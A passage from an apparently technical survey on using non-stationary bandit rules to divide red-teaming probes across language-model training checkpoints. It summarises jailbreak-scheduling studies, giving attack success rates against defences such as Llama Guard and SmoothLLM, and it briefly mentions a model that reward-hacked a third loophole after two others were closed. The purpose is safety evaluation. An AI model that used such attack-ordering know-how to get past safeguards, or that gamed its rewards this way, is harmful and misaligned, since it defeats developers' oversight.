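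A good bandit rule creates this shortage in quiet categories, so no rule can do very well on both stable and changing problems. Most rules with detectors therefore use *forced exploration*, which spreads a share of the probes across all arms regardless of the estimates. Liu and colleagues choose the arms for these probes at random, while M-UCB and GLR-klUCB play every arm in turn at regular intervals.

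In GLR-klUCB, the forced share is proportional to √(kK ln T / T), where k is one more than the number of restarts so far, so the share grows with every alarm. If the constant of proportionality is 1, each category in the running example initially gets one forced probe in every 59, or about seven per checkpoint. After one restart, it gets one in every 42, or nine to ten per checkpoint.

If C received only ten probes per checkpoint throughout, its quiet period would supply 90 results instead of 900. By checkpoint 20 it would have 60 results at the higher rate. The expected statistic would be 8.9, below the simple threshold of 10.5, so the series would probably end without an alarm. In practice, kl-UCB would send more probes to C as its failures reappeared, but only if the first few forced probes found some.

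*Diminishing Exploration* (Li, Hsieh and Huang, 2024) schedules frequent rounds of forced probes after each alarm, then lengthens the gaps between rounds roughly in proportion to the square root of the time since that alarm. With this schedule, the tester doesn't need to know the number of changes. However, the rounds are about three times as far apart nine checkpoints after an alarm as they are one checkpoint after it, and C's failures return after nine quiet checkpoints. Reserving the same minimum number of probes for every category at every checkpoint avoids these growing gaps.

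Forced exploration does not always reduce regret in simulations. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, tested several rules on five arms, running each rule 4,000 times for 100,000 plays. Versions of UCB and kl-UCB with a likelihood-ratio detector but no forced exploration had lower regret than GLR-klUCB, possibly because each restart makes the bandit algorithm try every arm again, which provides some exploration. Exploration from restarts would do little to detect failures that return in a category after a long period without alarms.

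The same simulations show how much detection depends on the size of a change. When random arms changed by 10 to 40 percentage points, GLR-klUCB declared an average of 8.3 changes in series that contained ten. In a harder setting, where the worst arm became the best by a margin of at most five points, it declared only 1.2.

### Restarting one category or all of them

CUSUM-UCB discards only the results from the arm that caused the alarm (a *local restart*), while M-UCB discards the results from every arm (a *global restart*). Besson and colleagues study both versions of GLR-klUCB and prove slightly stronger results for global restarts.

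A global restart can discard data that is still useful for estimating failure rates. Suppose C's return at checkpoint 15 triggers one. Category A has 1,500 probes by then, and its estimate has a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. If testers keep only the latest checkpoint's 100 probes, the standard deviation rises to 2.2 points, although A's rate has not changed. They also lose 1,400 probes of D, the rare and severe category for which a long record matters most.

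A global restart is more reasonable if changes tend to occur together. Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs*, argue that resetting only some arms helps only with prior information about the changes to expect. They cite earlier experiments in which local restarts had no clear advantage and sometimes did worse. An alarm in one arm can also warn of changes the detector has missed in others. In the reward-hacking experiments by Beigi and colleagues, hacking through the third loophole increased after the other two were closed.

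Checkpoint testers can get the benefit of both by using an alarm in C to prompt extra probes of every category at that checkpoint, while keeping the records for A, B and D unless those categories' own results show a change. The split with the largest statistic estimates when the change happened, so testers can start C's new record there and keep the latest results, which GLR-klUCB would discard. They should archive the older failures rather than delete them, since a fixed failure may return.

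Huang and colleagues also consider restarting only if the best arm has changed, but decide against it because finding the new best arm takes about as much data as relearning the whole problem.

### Using known checkpoint boundaries

In an ordinary bandit problem, a change can come at any play, so the likelihood-ratio test on 1,000 results has to examine 999 possible splits. If those results come from ten checkpoints and the surrounding system stays fixed, there are only nine possible splits. Testers can also run the test just once per checkpoint, after all its results are in.

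Besson and colleagues show that a change detector keeps its false-alarm guarantee when it examines fewer splits of the data and tests less often. In general this may delay detection slightly, but restricting the splits to checkpoint boundaries excludes only those where no change can have happened. Making fewer comparisons also permits a lower threshold.

Without restarts, each category has 190 comparisons over 20 checkpoints, because there is one split after checkpoint 2, two after checkpoint 3, and so on up to 19 after checkpoint 20. The four categories have 760 in total. At the conventional 5% significance level for each comparison, testers could expect about 38 false positives even if nothing changed. Many would overlap, since neighbouring comparisons share most of their data, but the testers would still restart repeatedly for no reason.

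Dividing the 5% equally among the 760 comparisons gives a threshold of about 8 by the standard large-sample approximation, which is rough when failures are few. This threshold is well below the general-purpose ones. C's return would need about 20 probes to reach it on average, instead of 36, and B's rise would cause an alarm at checkpoint 12 instead of 16.

The threshold rises slowly with the number of categories. To keep the overall false-alarm probability at 5% with K categories, testers can allow each category a probability of 5%/K. This adds ln K to the simple threshold, which is 1.4 for four categories and 4.6 for a hundred. The shortage of data is a larger problem, since 400 probes per checkpoint split among a hundred categories leave only four for each.

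Testers also add comparisons if they look at the results halfway through each checkpoint, or divide a category into subtypes after seeing where the failures fall. The calculation above does not cover these extra comparisons. Testers can avoid them by fixing the categories and test times before the series starts.

### Rules that work without knowing the number of changes

Unlike D-UCB and SW-UCB, several newer rules are *prior-free*, meaning they need no estimate of the number of breakpoints or the total drift. One of them, GLR-klUCB, has a guarantee that applies only if breakpoints are far enough apart for the detector to find each one. With the forced exploration described above and the threshold used in the proof, C's two breakpoints would have to be more than half a million probes apart, but they are 3,600 apart. The rule may still work well for C, as it did in simulations that violated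 the condition.

*AdSwitch*, which Auer and colleagues published in 2019, has a near-optimal regret bound without this condition. According to Besson and colleagues, the rule eliminates arms that appear inferior but returns to them at random to look for changes of various sizes. To check for a change of size Δ, it plays an arm 1/Δ² times in a row, up to a constant factor. Ignoring that factor, a 19-point change takes 28 probes and a five-point change takes 400, which is a whole checkpoint's budget.

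AdSwitch is also slow. Its number of operations grows with the fourth power of T, compared with the second power for GLR-klUCB. With four arms and 8,000 plays, AdSwitch needs on the order of 10¹⁶ operations. Besson and colleagues could test only a simplified version on short series, and GLR-klUCB greatly outperformed it.

The best-known general method is *MASTER*, which Wei and Luo published in 2021. It adapts an ordinary learning algorithm to changing conditions by running copies of it over periods of different lengths, some scheduled at random. Two tests compare the rewards with what the algorithm should achieve if nothing had changed, and MASTER restarts if the difference is too large. Its published regret bound is near-optimal whether change is measured by the number of breakpoints or by a variation budget, and it doesn't need to know either in advance.

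Gerogiannis and colleagues' 2024 paper showed that the tests are almost useless in practice. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the discrepancy cannot exceed 1, but in a series of 8,000 plays the threshold of the more sensitive test is never below 25. The paper proves that the two tests can both work only if there are at least 1.24 billion plays. With the settings Wei and Luo propose for bandits, even two arms require 143 billion. In the simulations with 100,000 plays, MASTER never declared a change and performed much like an algorithm that restarts at random.

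The second problem is in the proof. In *DARLING*, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026) report an error in a lemma that the regret analysis depends on. MASTER decides at random, with known probabilities, when to start its shorter copies. The proof needs the probability that a copy starts at a given time, given that the current block of plays has not ended. But an alarm can end a block early, and alarms depend on which copies have started. Knowing that the block is still running therefore changes the probability, but the proof uses the original value.

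Gerogiannis and colleagues know of no fix for the proof and doubt that an easy one exists. MASTER's regret bound is therefore unproved, though it may still be true. Older comparisons, including the table of algorithms in *Diminishing Exploration*, list the bound as established. Both criticisms come from a group developing competing methods, but the first is easy to check from the published thresholds, and the second identifies the exact step that fails.

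### Detection Augmented Learning

Huang and colleagues' 2025 design keeps the bandit algorithm and the detector separate, so users can combine any suitable bandit algorithm with any suitable detector. The bandit algorithm never receives results from forced plays, so its usual regret guarantee still applies between restarts. The total regret then divides into parts for false alarms, detection delays, forced exploration and ordinary learning.

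*Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) extended this design to nine kinds of bandit problem. Its method, Detection Augmented Learning (DAL), restarts everything after an alarm in any monitored series. DAL can use the likelihood-ratio test or a related test that sums the evidence over all possible splits instead of taking the largest value.

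Some of these problems resemble red-teaming more closely than the basic bandit does, because one play can reveal several results. If graders check each transcript for several types of failure, a single probe can supply data to several detectors. DAL needs only enough forced plays to cover all the monitored series, and it divides the false-alarm probability among those series.

DAL's regret bound matches or improves on the best earlier bounds for the problems it covers. DAL does not need the number or size of the changes as inputs, but the bound holds only if the changes are detectable and far enough apart. In the main synthetic experiments, which did not enforce this separation, each series had 50,000 plays and an average of about 9, 76 or 660 changes. DAL had lower regret than the rival methods, including discounted and sliding-window rules. Its lead narrowed as changes became more frequent,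 because it missed more of them. On nine real-world datasets, including advertising clicks, clinical trials and processor settings, it came first or nearly tied for first.

Each of these comparisons averages results over only 15 runs, and none involves red-teaming. They are still good evidence that detection can beat steady forgetting when conditions stay the same for long periods and then change sharply.

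Gerogiannis and colleagues also tested drift that followed a random walk, mainly comparing DAL with WeightUCB, a discounted rule that was given the true amount of drift in each run. For slow drift, WeightUCB's regret was up to 7.3 times DAL's. For faster drift, WeightUCB did better in two of the three problem types, because the old results became misleading before the detector had enough evidence to restart. The theorem does not cover drift of this kind.

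The theorem's schedule forces exploration too rarely for a small budget. With four categories and 8,000 probes, the formula schedules a round of forced probes about once every 29,000 probes, so each category would get only one forced probe at the start and one after each restart. In the experiments with finitely many options, the detector also uses the results of plays that the bandit algorithm chose. In checkpoint testing, almost all the evidence would come from those plays, and quiet categories would again receive few of them.

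A final set of experiments tested a rule that gave more forced plays to options whose results already showed signs of a change, rather than taking the options in turn. It still played every option in each block. The detector in these experiments used only the results of forced plays. In series of 50,000 plays, the new rule cut the average delay for detected changes from 1,624 plays to 1,030 and raised the number detected from 5.1 to 6.3 out of 9.3. Regret was almost the same, at 3,055 for taking turns and 3,083 for the new rule. In series of a million plays, the new rule cut the delay by more than half and regret by 13%.

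Checkpoint testers could do the same in two stages. They would first run each category's reserved probes, then use part of the remaining budget on categories whose statistics had risen but not reached the threshold. For example, if ten probes of category C at checkpoint 15 produced two failures, its statistic of 4.1 would not justify a restart, but it would be a good reason to run another 30 probes before the next checkpoint.

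## What bandit experiments in red-teaming have found

Several published experiments have used bandit rules to choose attacks on real language models. Each arm is usually an attack or a style of attack, and a successful attack counts as the reward. The results show how much adaptive choice helps and how well success rates measured under one set of conditions carry over to another.

### Thirty attacks and three defences

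*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) deals most directly with the reuse of old results. The tester has a fixed library of 30 attacks and may try up to five on each harmful request, stopping at the first success. The history is each attack's success rate on 50 earlier requests. The evaluation uses 100 new requests from the JailbreakBench collection and compares four ways of ordering the attacks:

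- *Fixed ranking* tries them in order of historical success rate, whatever the request.
- *Thompson sampling* starts from the historical rates, draws a new order for the attacks before each request, and updates its counts afterwards.
- *LLM-guided ranking* has the language model GPT-4o order the attacks for each request, using the historical rates and descriptions of the attacks and the target.
- *LLM-guided ranking with feedback* adjusts that order according to results on earlier requests.

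Past attack results are very useful while conditions stay the same. On GPT-5.2 with no added defence, trying attacks in the fixed ranking's order succeeded at the first attempt on 36% of requests and within five attempts on 77%. Random order reduced these figures to 5% and 19%. It also reduced first-attempt success from 92% to 15% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 59% to 18% on Gemma-4-26B.

The exact size of these losses may depend heavily on chance. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, trying attacks in random order succeeded on 15% of requests at the first attempt but on 72% within three. If the order were reshuffled for every request, three attempts would on average succeed at most three times as often as one, or about 45% of the time. This suggests that the experiment used a single random order for all requests, in which case the first-attempt figure mostly reflects whichever attack happened to come first.

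Thompson sampling made up for much of the missing history by learning from feedback. With no history, it succeeded at the first attempt on 40% of requests to GPT-5.2, compared with 43% when it started from the historical rates. Within five attempts, the success rates were 64% and 78%, respectively. Starting without history is equivalent to a global restart, so these differences show roughly how much a restart lowers the success rate when nothing has changed.

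Exploration can also lower first-attempt success. Thompson sampling's first-attempt success rate was lower than the fixed ranking's by 6 percentage points on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 9 on Gemma-4-26B, where the historical ranking was already good.

The study then added defences to GPT-5.2, one at a time. Backtranslation infers the underlying request from the model's response, SmoothLLM tests altered copies of the prompt, and Llama Guard, a separate model, classifies inputs and outputs as safe or unsafe. The table gives attack success on the first attempt, then within five attempts.

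| Defence | Fixed ranking | Thompson sampling | LLM-guided | LLM-guided with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36%, 77% | 43%, 78% | 39%, 79% | 44%, 80% |
| Backtranslation | 12%, 62% | 25%, 62% | 31%, 67% | 39%, 67% |
| SmoothLLM | 27%, 51% | 26%, 55% | 27%, 54% | 28%, 55% |
| Llama Guard | 3%, 19% | 5%, 25% | 5%, 28% | 14%, 35% |

With Llama Guard, the fixed ranking's success within five attempts fell from 77% to 19%. (The random order also scored 19% without a defence, but this is a coincidence.) Some of this fall came from the defence blocking attacks in general, which no reordering could undo. But the historical ranking was also out of date. The attack previously ranked first dropped out of the top ten, and the one ranked seventh became the best, so a tester who followed the old ranking for five attempts would never try it.

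The best method reached 34.6%, so at least 16 of the 58 lost points were due to the order of the attacks. Thompson sampling recovered only 6 of them, reaching 25.4%. Even that gain is uncertain, because 19 successes in 100 requests are compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 28%. Using the same requests for both methods makes the comparison somewhat more precise than this range implies.

Backtranslation had a milder effect. Thompson sampling raised the first-attempt success rate from 12% to 25% but did not change the success rate within five attempts. Apparently, the top of the old ranking still contained useful attacks, but they were in the wrong order.

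The study tested Thompson sampling without history only on undefended models, so it is unknown whether stale history was better or worse than none. Testers would need to know this to decide whether to discard old results after a change.

### How quickly history gives way

Thompson sampling gave each attack a starting distribution of Beta(5p + 1, 5(1 − p) + 1), where p is the attack's historical success rate and 5 is the *prior strength*. The history came from 50 requests but counts only as much as five new attempts, which is a one-off discount of 0.1 in power prior terms.

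The prior strength determines how quickly new results change an attack's estimated success rate. Suppose an attack used to succeed 80% of the time and now always fails. With a strength of 5, the estimate falls to 50% after 3 failures and to 20% after 18. If all 50 old results counted in full, the same drops would take 30 and 153 failures. With Llama Guard in place, Thompson sampling made about 443 attempts per run, an average of 15 per attack, so old results counted in full would have outweighed new ones throughout the run.

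A low strength also makes the early choices more random. Before any feedback, an attack with a historical rate of 60% would rank above one with a rate of 80% about 27% of the time. This helps explain why Thompson sampling did worse than the fixed ranking where the history was good. The study did not test any strengths between 0 (no history) and 5.

How much weight earlier results should get depends on how many new results testers expect. In the running example, each category gets 100 new probes per checkpoint, so counting all earlier results as five probes (a discount of λ ≈ 0.05) would be almost the same as discarding them. For category B, which drifts steadily, the best discount was about 0.5, which makes the old results count as 100 probes in a long series.

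LLM-guided ranking with feedback stays closer to its starting order. Each attack gets between 1 and 30 points for its place in GPT-4o's ranking, plus ln((1 + successes)/(1 + failures)). With this formula, 100 failures and no successes lower an attack's score by only 4.6 points, or about five places. The method still did best with Llama Guard, probably because GPT-4o gave it a better starting order and a shift of a few places is enough to bring new attacks into the first five.

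The model and the defence stay the same within a run, and neither method discounts older results. The study also resets the counts before each new condition, so it doesn't test how any rule handles a change partway through.

The order of the requests also affected the results. Across five orders, Thompson sampling's success rate within five attempts varied by 2 to 8 points, depending on the target and defence. With Llama Guard it varied by 7 points, slightly more than its average advantage over the fixed ranking. LLM-guided ranking with feedback varied by at most 2 points. A difference of several points between two checkpoints could therefore come from the order of the requests, even if the model had not changed.

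The counts are also unreliable as estimates of failure rates. The tester stops at the first success, and so tries the second attack in the order only on requests where the first did not work. If some requests are harder than others for every attack, the second attack's recorded success rate will be too low.

### How much adaptive choice adds

Adaptive choice helps most when some attacks work far better than others. Horal, Pina and colleagues (2025), in *RedTWIZ*, describe an automated attacker built for the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, a contest between teams attacking and teams defending AI coding assistants. They tested four ways of choosing among seven attack strategies. Each test began with 200 conversations split equally among the strategies, followed by 200 that the rule under test allocated. These are the success rates in the second 200:

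| Rule | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | Amazon Nova Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 78% | 29% | 80% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 85% | 57% | 85% |
| UCB | 84% | 65.5% | 87.5% |
| Thompson sampling | 84% | 70.5% | 87% |

Epsilon-greedy uses the strategy with the best record, except for a fixed share of choices made at random. All three adaptive rules roughly doubled the success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the other two models, most strategies worked most of the time, which left little to gain. The differences between UCB and Thompson sampling are within the noise expected from 200 conversations.

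Horal and colleagues chose UCB for the contest because it spread its attempts more widely. On Llama 3.1 8B, Thompson sampling gave no conversations to two of the seven strategies. But spreading attempts widely was a disadvantage when the same team used UCB to choose among ten categories of harmful goal. UCB split the conversations almost equally, giving each category between 8.7% and 11.6%, because there were too few results per category for the bonus it adds for uncertainty to shrink. Epsilon-greedy gave 24% of conversations to one category and had a slightly higher success rate, 87.5% compared with 85% for UCB.

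*Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) trained ten attack generators, each specialised in one style, and let UCB or epsilon-greedy choose among them. On GPT-4o, UCB succeeded on 29.8% of requests at the first attempt and on 93.3% within ten. A response counted as a success if it contained no typical refusal phrases, a criterion that can greatly inflate success rates, as the Gemma comparison showed.

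Most of the success came from the generators. On Llama 3.1 8B, choosing styles at random succeeded at the first attempt on 55.8% of requests, and adding the bandit rule raised this to 58.7%, a difference of three requests out of about 104. The bandit rule helped more when Ziakas and colleagues used an untrained generator, raising success from 38.5% to 50.9%.

They also propose using the rule's choices to diagnose a model's weaknesses, but their results give reason for caution. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, epsilon-greedy used one style for 71% of its attempts, while UCB used a different style most often, for 35%. A rule can settle on an arm because of early luck, so an arm's share of attempts is weak evidence about its failure rate.

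The largest gains came in the experiment with the most options and trials. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combined about 50,500 harmful requests with 13,300 tactics, giving more than 670 million pairs. These were far too many to treat as separate arms, so a small neural network predicted success from the content of each pair, and a form of Thompson sampling chose among 500 random candidates at every trial. Over 10,000 trials, this method succeeded 57% of the time on Mistral 7B, compared with 25% for random pairs, and 45% of the time on Llama 3 70B, compared with 9%. A more exploratory setting had lower success rates, 36% and 16%, but its successful attacks were more varied.

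None of these three systems discounts old results, and each faces a fixed target throughout a run. Zymet and colleagues plot a 200-trial moving average but do not use it to choose attacks. Their selection rule measures uncertainty by adding up evidence from all past trials, so if the target changed after several thousand trials, the rule would be slow to return to combinations that used to fail.

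Adaptive choice can also help with tests that involve no attacker. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) replayed 824 recorded trials of a customer-service agent on 70 airline scenarios. They weighted failures from 1 to 5 by their consequences, so a failed irreversible action counted five times as much as a failed lookup. With 50 trials, Thompson sampling found 86% of the weighted failures that a tester with perfect knowledge could have found, while an equal split found 25%. A simpler rule, which multiplied each scenario's weight by its observed failure rate and made 10% of its choices at random, found 82%. Most of the benefit therefore came from using the weights and past failures, rather than from Thompson sampling in particular.

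Thompson sampling's advantage shrank as the budget grew, and the equal split found 81% at 700 trials. Thompson sampling did better partly because it used only 2.8% of its 50 trials on scenarios that never failed in the recordings, compared with 34% for the equal split. Testing those scenarios so rarely is efficient for one fixed agent but risky once the agent changes.

### How far results carry over to another model

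Zymet and colleagues also trained their rule on one model and used it on another without further learning. The rule trained on Llama 3 70B succeeded 55.5% of the time on Mistral 7B, almost as often as a rule trained on Mistral 7B itself (56.7%). The rule trained on Mistral 7B succeeded 25% of the time on Llama 3 70B, compared with 45% for a rule trained on that model and 9% for random pairs. These comparisons somewhat overstate how well the rules transfer, because the figures for rules trained and used on the same model include early trials, before the rules had learned much.

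*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern after applying bandit rules to 70 attacks on 15 open-weight models. A rule trained on Gemma 3 12B succeeded 87% of the time on the larger Gemma 3 27B, 2 percentage points less than a rule trained on the larger model directly. A rule trained on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded only 21% of the time on Grok, a commercial model. As with Llama Guard, some of that shortfall may be because Grok is better protected, since there is no result for a rule trained on Grok to compare against.

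The contest gives a closer parallel to successive versions of one model, because all the defending teams started from the same base system. In the second tournament, one of the strategies used by Horal and colleagues succeeded 16% of the time against one defender and 77% against another, yet it had the highest success rate against four of the five defenders. The ranking of attacks can thus hold even when the old success rates become badly wrong. Testers could still have used the old ranking to look for failures, but they could not have relied on the old rates to estimate the current failure rate.

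The defenders also changed between tournaments, and Horal and colleagues' overall success rate went from 28% to 35% to 12%. They attribute the final drop partly to stronger defenders, but they had also changed their own attacks and planning, so the figures don't measure how quickly old results became outdated.

The experiment closest to a real checkpoint series did not use a bandit rule. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacking model for 24 rounds and retrained the target after every second round. Tava matched each new attack with the most similar one from the previous round. Attacks whose match had succeeded worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those whose match had failed, and this advantage persisted after the target was retrained.

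Each update was small, about 12 training steps, and each condition was run only once. Still, the result is evidence against discarding all earlier results at each checkpoint. After a small update, old successes can still help locate new ones, although adding Llama Guard made the best old attack a poor choice.

### The missing comparison of forgetting rules

Changing the defence is a useful substitute for changing the checkpoint, although adding Llama Guard, a whole second model, is probably a larger change than most steps between adjacent checkpoints. The defence experiment also includes only one change per run, so it cannot show how a rule performs under slow drift or when a failure disappears and returns.

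No published experiment appears to have compared discounts, windows and restarts in red-teaming on a real series of checkpoints. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists red-teaming that accounts for model updates as an open problem. *Active Attacks* (2025) comes close to testing a restart, though it does not use a bandit rule. It periodically gives the target more safety training and resets the attacking model to its initial weights, so that the attacker searches for new weaknesses instead of repeating old attacks.

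*ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) applies discounting to a related problem: sending each user's request to one of several language models whose quality and price may change without notice. With γ = 0.997 per request, a result keeps about 37% of its weight after 333 requests. Like D-UCB, the system widens the padding for models it has rarely chosen recently, but only up to a limit. It adapted to shifts in both quality and price, with gains in answer quality of up to 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1. Discounting is easier in routing than in red-teaming, because every user request supplies a new result at no extra cost, while red-teamers have to pay for each probe.

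To compare forgetting rules for red-teaming, testers could run every attack on every request once at each checkpoint, then replay the same recorded results under each rule, as Maji and Ghose Chowdhury did with their single agent. With 30 attacks, 100 requests and 20 checkpoints, this would take 60,000 graded attempts.

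## Dividing the budget when the aim is not to find the most failures

A tester who minimizes regret tries to find as many failures as possible, whichever category they come from. A developer deciding whether to release a model usually wants to know other things, such as how high each failure rate is, whether any rate exceeds a tolerated level, or how much harm the model would do in use. Each aim calls for a different division of probes among the categories.

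At checkpoint 14 of the running example, the model fails on 5% of probes in category A, 15% in B, 1% in C and 0.1% in D, the severe category. The table shows how testers could divide that checkpoint's 400 probes if they already knew these rates. The last column gives the chance of at least one failure in D.

| Aim | A | B | C | D | Chance of a failure in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (even split) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10% |
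| Most failures found, using SW-UCB | 68 | 239 | 48 | 45 | 4% |
| Smallest total variance | 124 | 202 | 56 | 18 | 2% |
| Same standard deviation for every rate | 102 | 275 | 21 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Same relative error for every rate | 7 | 2 | 35 | 356 | 30% |
| Deciding whether each rate is below 3% | 160 | 4 | 160 | 76 | 7% |
| The same, but with a limit of 0.5% for D | 15 | 0 | 15 | 370 | 31% |
| Estimating expected harm, with D weighted 100 | 23 | 37 | 10 | 330 | 28% |

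D's share runs from 2 probes to 370. SW-UCB falls near the lower end, even though its wide padding keeps its split fairly even.

### Measuring the rates

One more probe of a category lowers the variance of its estimate, p(1−p)/n, by about p(1−p)/n². The sum of the four variances is smallest when one more probe would lower each of them by the same amount, which happens when n is proportional to √(p(1−p)). Statisticians call this *Neyman allocation*, after Jerzy Neyman, who described it in 1934 for surveys that sample several groups of a population.

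Measuring every rate equally well requires the estimates to have equal variances, so n must be proportional to p(1−p). This gives B even more probes than Neyman allocation does, and every estimate then has a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. Under an even split, the standard deviation ranges from 0.3 points for D to 3.6 for B.

Both rules give D very few probes because a rate near zero varies little from sample to sample. But under Neyman allocation, the estimate for D has a standard deviation of 0.7 points, which is seven times D's actual rate. To get the same relative error for all four rates, testers would set n in proportion to (1−p)/p, which gives D 356 of the 400 probes. Even then, each estimate has a standard deviation of about 1.7 times the true rate. 400 probes are too few to measure all four rates with useful relative precision, however they are divided.

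Testers don't know the failure rates beforehand, and using observed rates in these formulas can badly misallocate probes. If D has produced no failures in 100 probes, its estimated variance is zero, so Neyman allocation never probes it again. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, D's estimated failure rate is about 1% instead, and it gets 51 probes.

Carpentier and colleagues solved the problem with a bandit rule in 2011. The rule divides an upper confidence bound on each arm's variance by the arm's number of plays so far, then plays the arm with the highest result. As in UCB, an arm with few results has a wide bound, which keeps it from dropping out of testing. Because the aim is equal precision, the plays approach the p(1−p) split over time. Carpentier and Munos applied a similar idea to Neyman allocation.

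### Deciding whether each rate is tolerable

A developer may only need to know which failure rates exceed a tolerated level. Probes are then most useful in categories whose rates are close to that level. At checkpoint 14, a few probes are enough to show that B exceeds a 3% limit, and the decision is the same whether B's rate is 12% or 18%.

In the *thresholding bandit problem*, the player has a fixed number of plays and must sort the arms into those above and those below a given level. Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier published a simple rule for it in 2016. Leaving out a small tolerance term, the rule plays the arm with the lowest value of

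√Nᵢ × |x̄ᵢ − θ|

where θ is the tolerated level. Keeping these values equal makes each arm's share of plays proportional to 1/(its gap from θ)². The rule doesn't require any estimate of how hard the problem is, and its probability of making a mistake falls exponentially with the budget, at a rate that no other rule can improve on by more than a constant factor.

A and C are both two percentage points from the 3% limit, so they get 160 probes each. A's estimate is noisier, however, because its failure rate is 5% and C's is 1%. A would wrongly appear to meet the limit about 9% of the time, while C would wrongly appear to break it only about 2% of the time. In a safety test, wrongly passing A is the worse mistake.

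The split also depends heavily on the developer's limits. A severe failure should have a stricter limit, and lowering D's to 0.5% raises its share from 76 probes to 370. Some of that increase occurs because the rule assumes that all arms are equally noisy. If testers instead measure the distance from the limit with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in kl-UCB, D gets 183 probes, A 152, C 56 and B 9.

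Neither share is enough to show with 95% confidence that D's failure rate is below 0.5%. That would take 598 probes without a failure, which is more than the checkpoint's whole budget. Testers could reach that number only by counting results from earlier checkpoints, which would mean assuming that D's rate has not drifted.

### Limiting expected harm

To estimate how much harm a model would do, testers can multiply each category's failure rate, p, by a weight and add up the results. The weight should reflect how severe a failure would be and how often users make requests of that kind. By Neyman's argument, testers should then divide the probes among categories in proportion to the weight times √(p(1−p)).

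Suppose a failure in D is 100 times as harmful as one in A, B or C. The expected harm per probe is then 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.31, and D contributes almost a third of it. Putting 330 of the 400 probes on D reduces the standard deviation of the total harm estimate from 0.32 under an even split to 0.19. The estimate is still imprecise, since 0.19 is more than half of 0.31.

The choice of weight matters more than the choice of formula. D gets 18 probes with a weight of 1 and 128 with a weight of 10. With a weight of 5, the top of the 1-to-5 scale Maji and Ghose Chowdhury used for their customer-service agent, it would get 76. Few developers could say confidently whether one kind of failure is 10 or 100 times as bad as another, but they can at least record their chosen weight before testing starts.

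Weighting failures by severity, a different method, directs much less of the budget to D. A tester who always probed the category with the highest product of severity weight and failure rate would choose D at checkpoint 14 only if D's weight exceeded 150. Even then, the tester would first have to see a failure in D, because the product is zero when the observed failure rate is zero.

A split that suits one checkpoint can also give a category too few probes at the next. At checkpoint 15, C's failure rate returns to 20%. If testers are still using the severity-weighted split, C gets ten probes, and there is an 11% chance that none of them finds a failure. Giving every category a minimum number of probes would limit this risk under any of these aims.

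### Spreading probes across checkpoints

The budget also has to cover 20 checkpoints. Only probes of the last one measure the released model without error from drift. Earlier probes show how failure rates are changing and can reveal a problem in time to fix it.

The next table compares three ways of allocating 8,000 probes across checkpoints. Each plan splits a checkpoint's probes equally among categories, and the second reserves half the budget for checkpoint 20. The alarm dates are calculated using the likelihood-ratio detector with its simple threshold, assuming that every checkpoint produces its expected number of failures.

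| | Even spread | Half at the end | All at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes per category at each earlier checkpoint | 100 | 53 | 0 |
| Probes per category at checkpoint 20 | 100 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Standard deviation of B's final rate, points | 4.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Chance of a failure in D at checkpoint 20 | 10% | 63% | 86% |
| Checkpoint at which C's return is noticed | 15 | 15 | 20 |
| Checkpoint at which B's rise is noticed | 16 | 20 | 20 |

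Under the even spread, pooling the last three checkpoints would reduce the typical error for B to about 2.5 points, including a lag of one point. That is still about twice the error of the second plan.

Saving half the budget does not hurt detection of C's return, because 53 probes are plenty to reveal a jump from 1% to 20%. But it delays the alarm for B by four checkpoints, until training has finished. If testers saved the whole budget for the end, they would see that B and C have high failure rates, but they could not tell when the rates rose or which stretch of training was responsible.

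Concentrating the budget on the last checkpoint also assumes that no other will follow it. If the final tests find a serious problem and the developer retrains the model to fix it, the 4,000 final probes will have tested checkpoint 20, and the new checkpoint 21 will be untested. Testers who save probes for the end should therefore hold some back for a second round.

### Cheap screening and deep tests

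Another approach is to run a few probes everywhere and many where those few suggest a change. For the running example, the 8,000 probes could go as follows:

- 250 probes of each category at checkpoint 1, to establish the starting rates (1,000 in all)
- 25 probes of each category at each of checkpoints 2 to 19, as a screen (1,800)
- 550 probes of each category at checkpoint 20 (2,200)
- 3,000 probes in reserve, enough for ten follow-up tests of 300 probes each

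The testers run a follow-up when a screen's result would be unlikely at the rate found in the category's last deep test. While C's rate is 1%, two failures in 25 probes would be enough. When C's rate returns to 20% at checkpoint 15, the screen has a 97% chance of triggering a follow-up. The testers would then have 325 probes of C at that checkpoint, and their estimate of its rate would have a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 4.0 under the even spread.

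B starts at 2%, so three failures in 25 would trigger a follow-up. The chance that this has happened is 53% by checkpoint 6 and 90% by checkpoint 9, long before the likelihood-ratio alarm at checkpoint 16. The screen is faster because its trigger is much looser. A false alarm uses only 300 probes and discards no old results, so testers can accept a 1% to 3% chance of one per category at each checkpoint. They need to compare each screen with the last deep test. If they compared it with the previous screen, they would usually be unable to distinguish B's one-point steps from noise.

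The screening plan gives D 1,250 probes, compared with 2,000 under the even spread, which lowers the chance of seeing any failure over the series from 86% to 71%. Any single failure in D should trigger a follow-up, but with 25 probes per checkpoint, the chance of seeing one at each checkpoint is only 2.5%.

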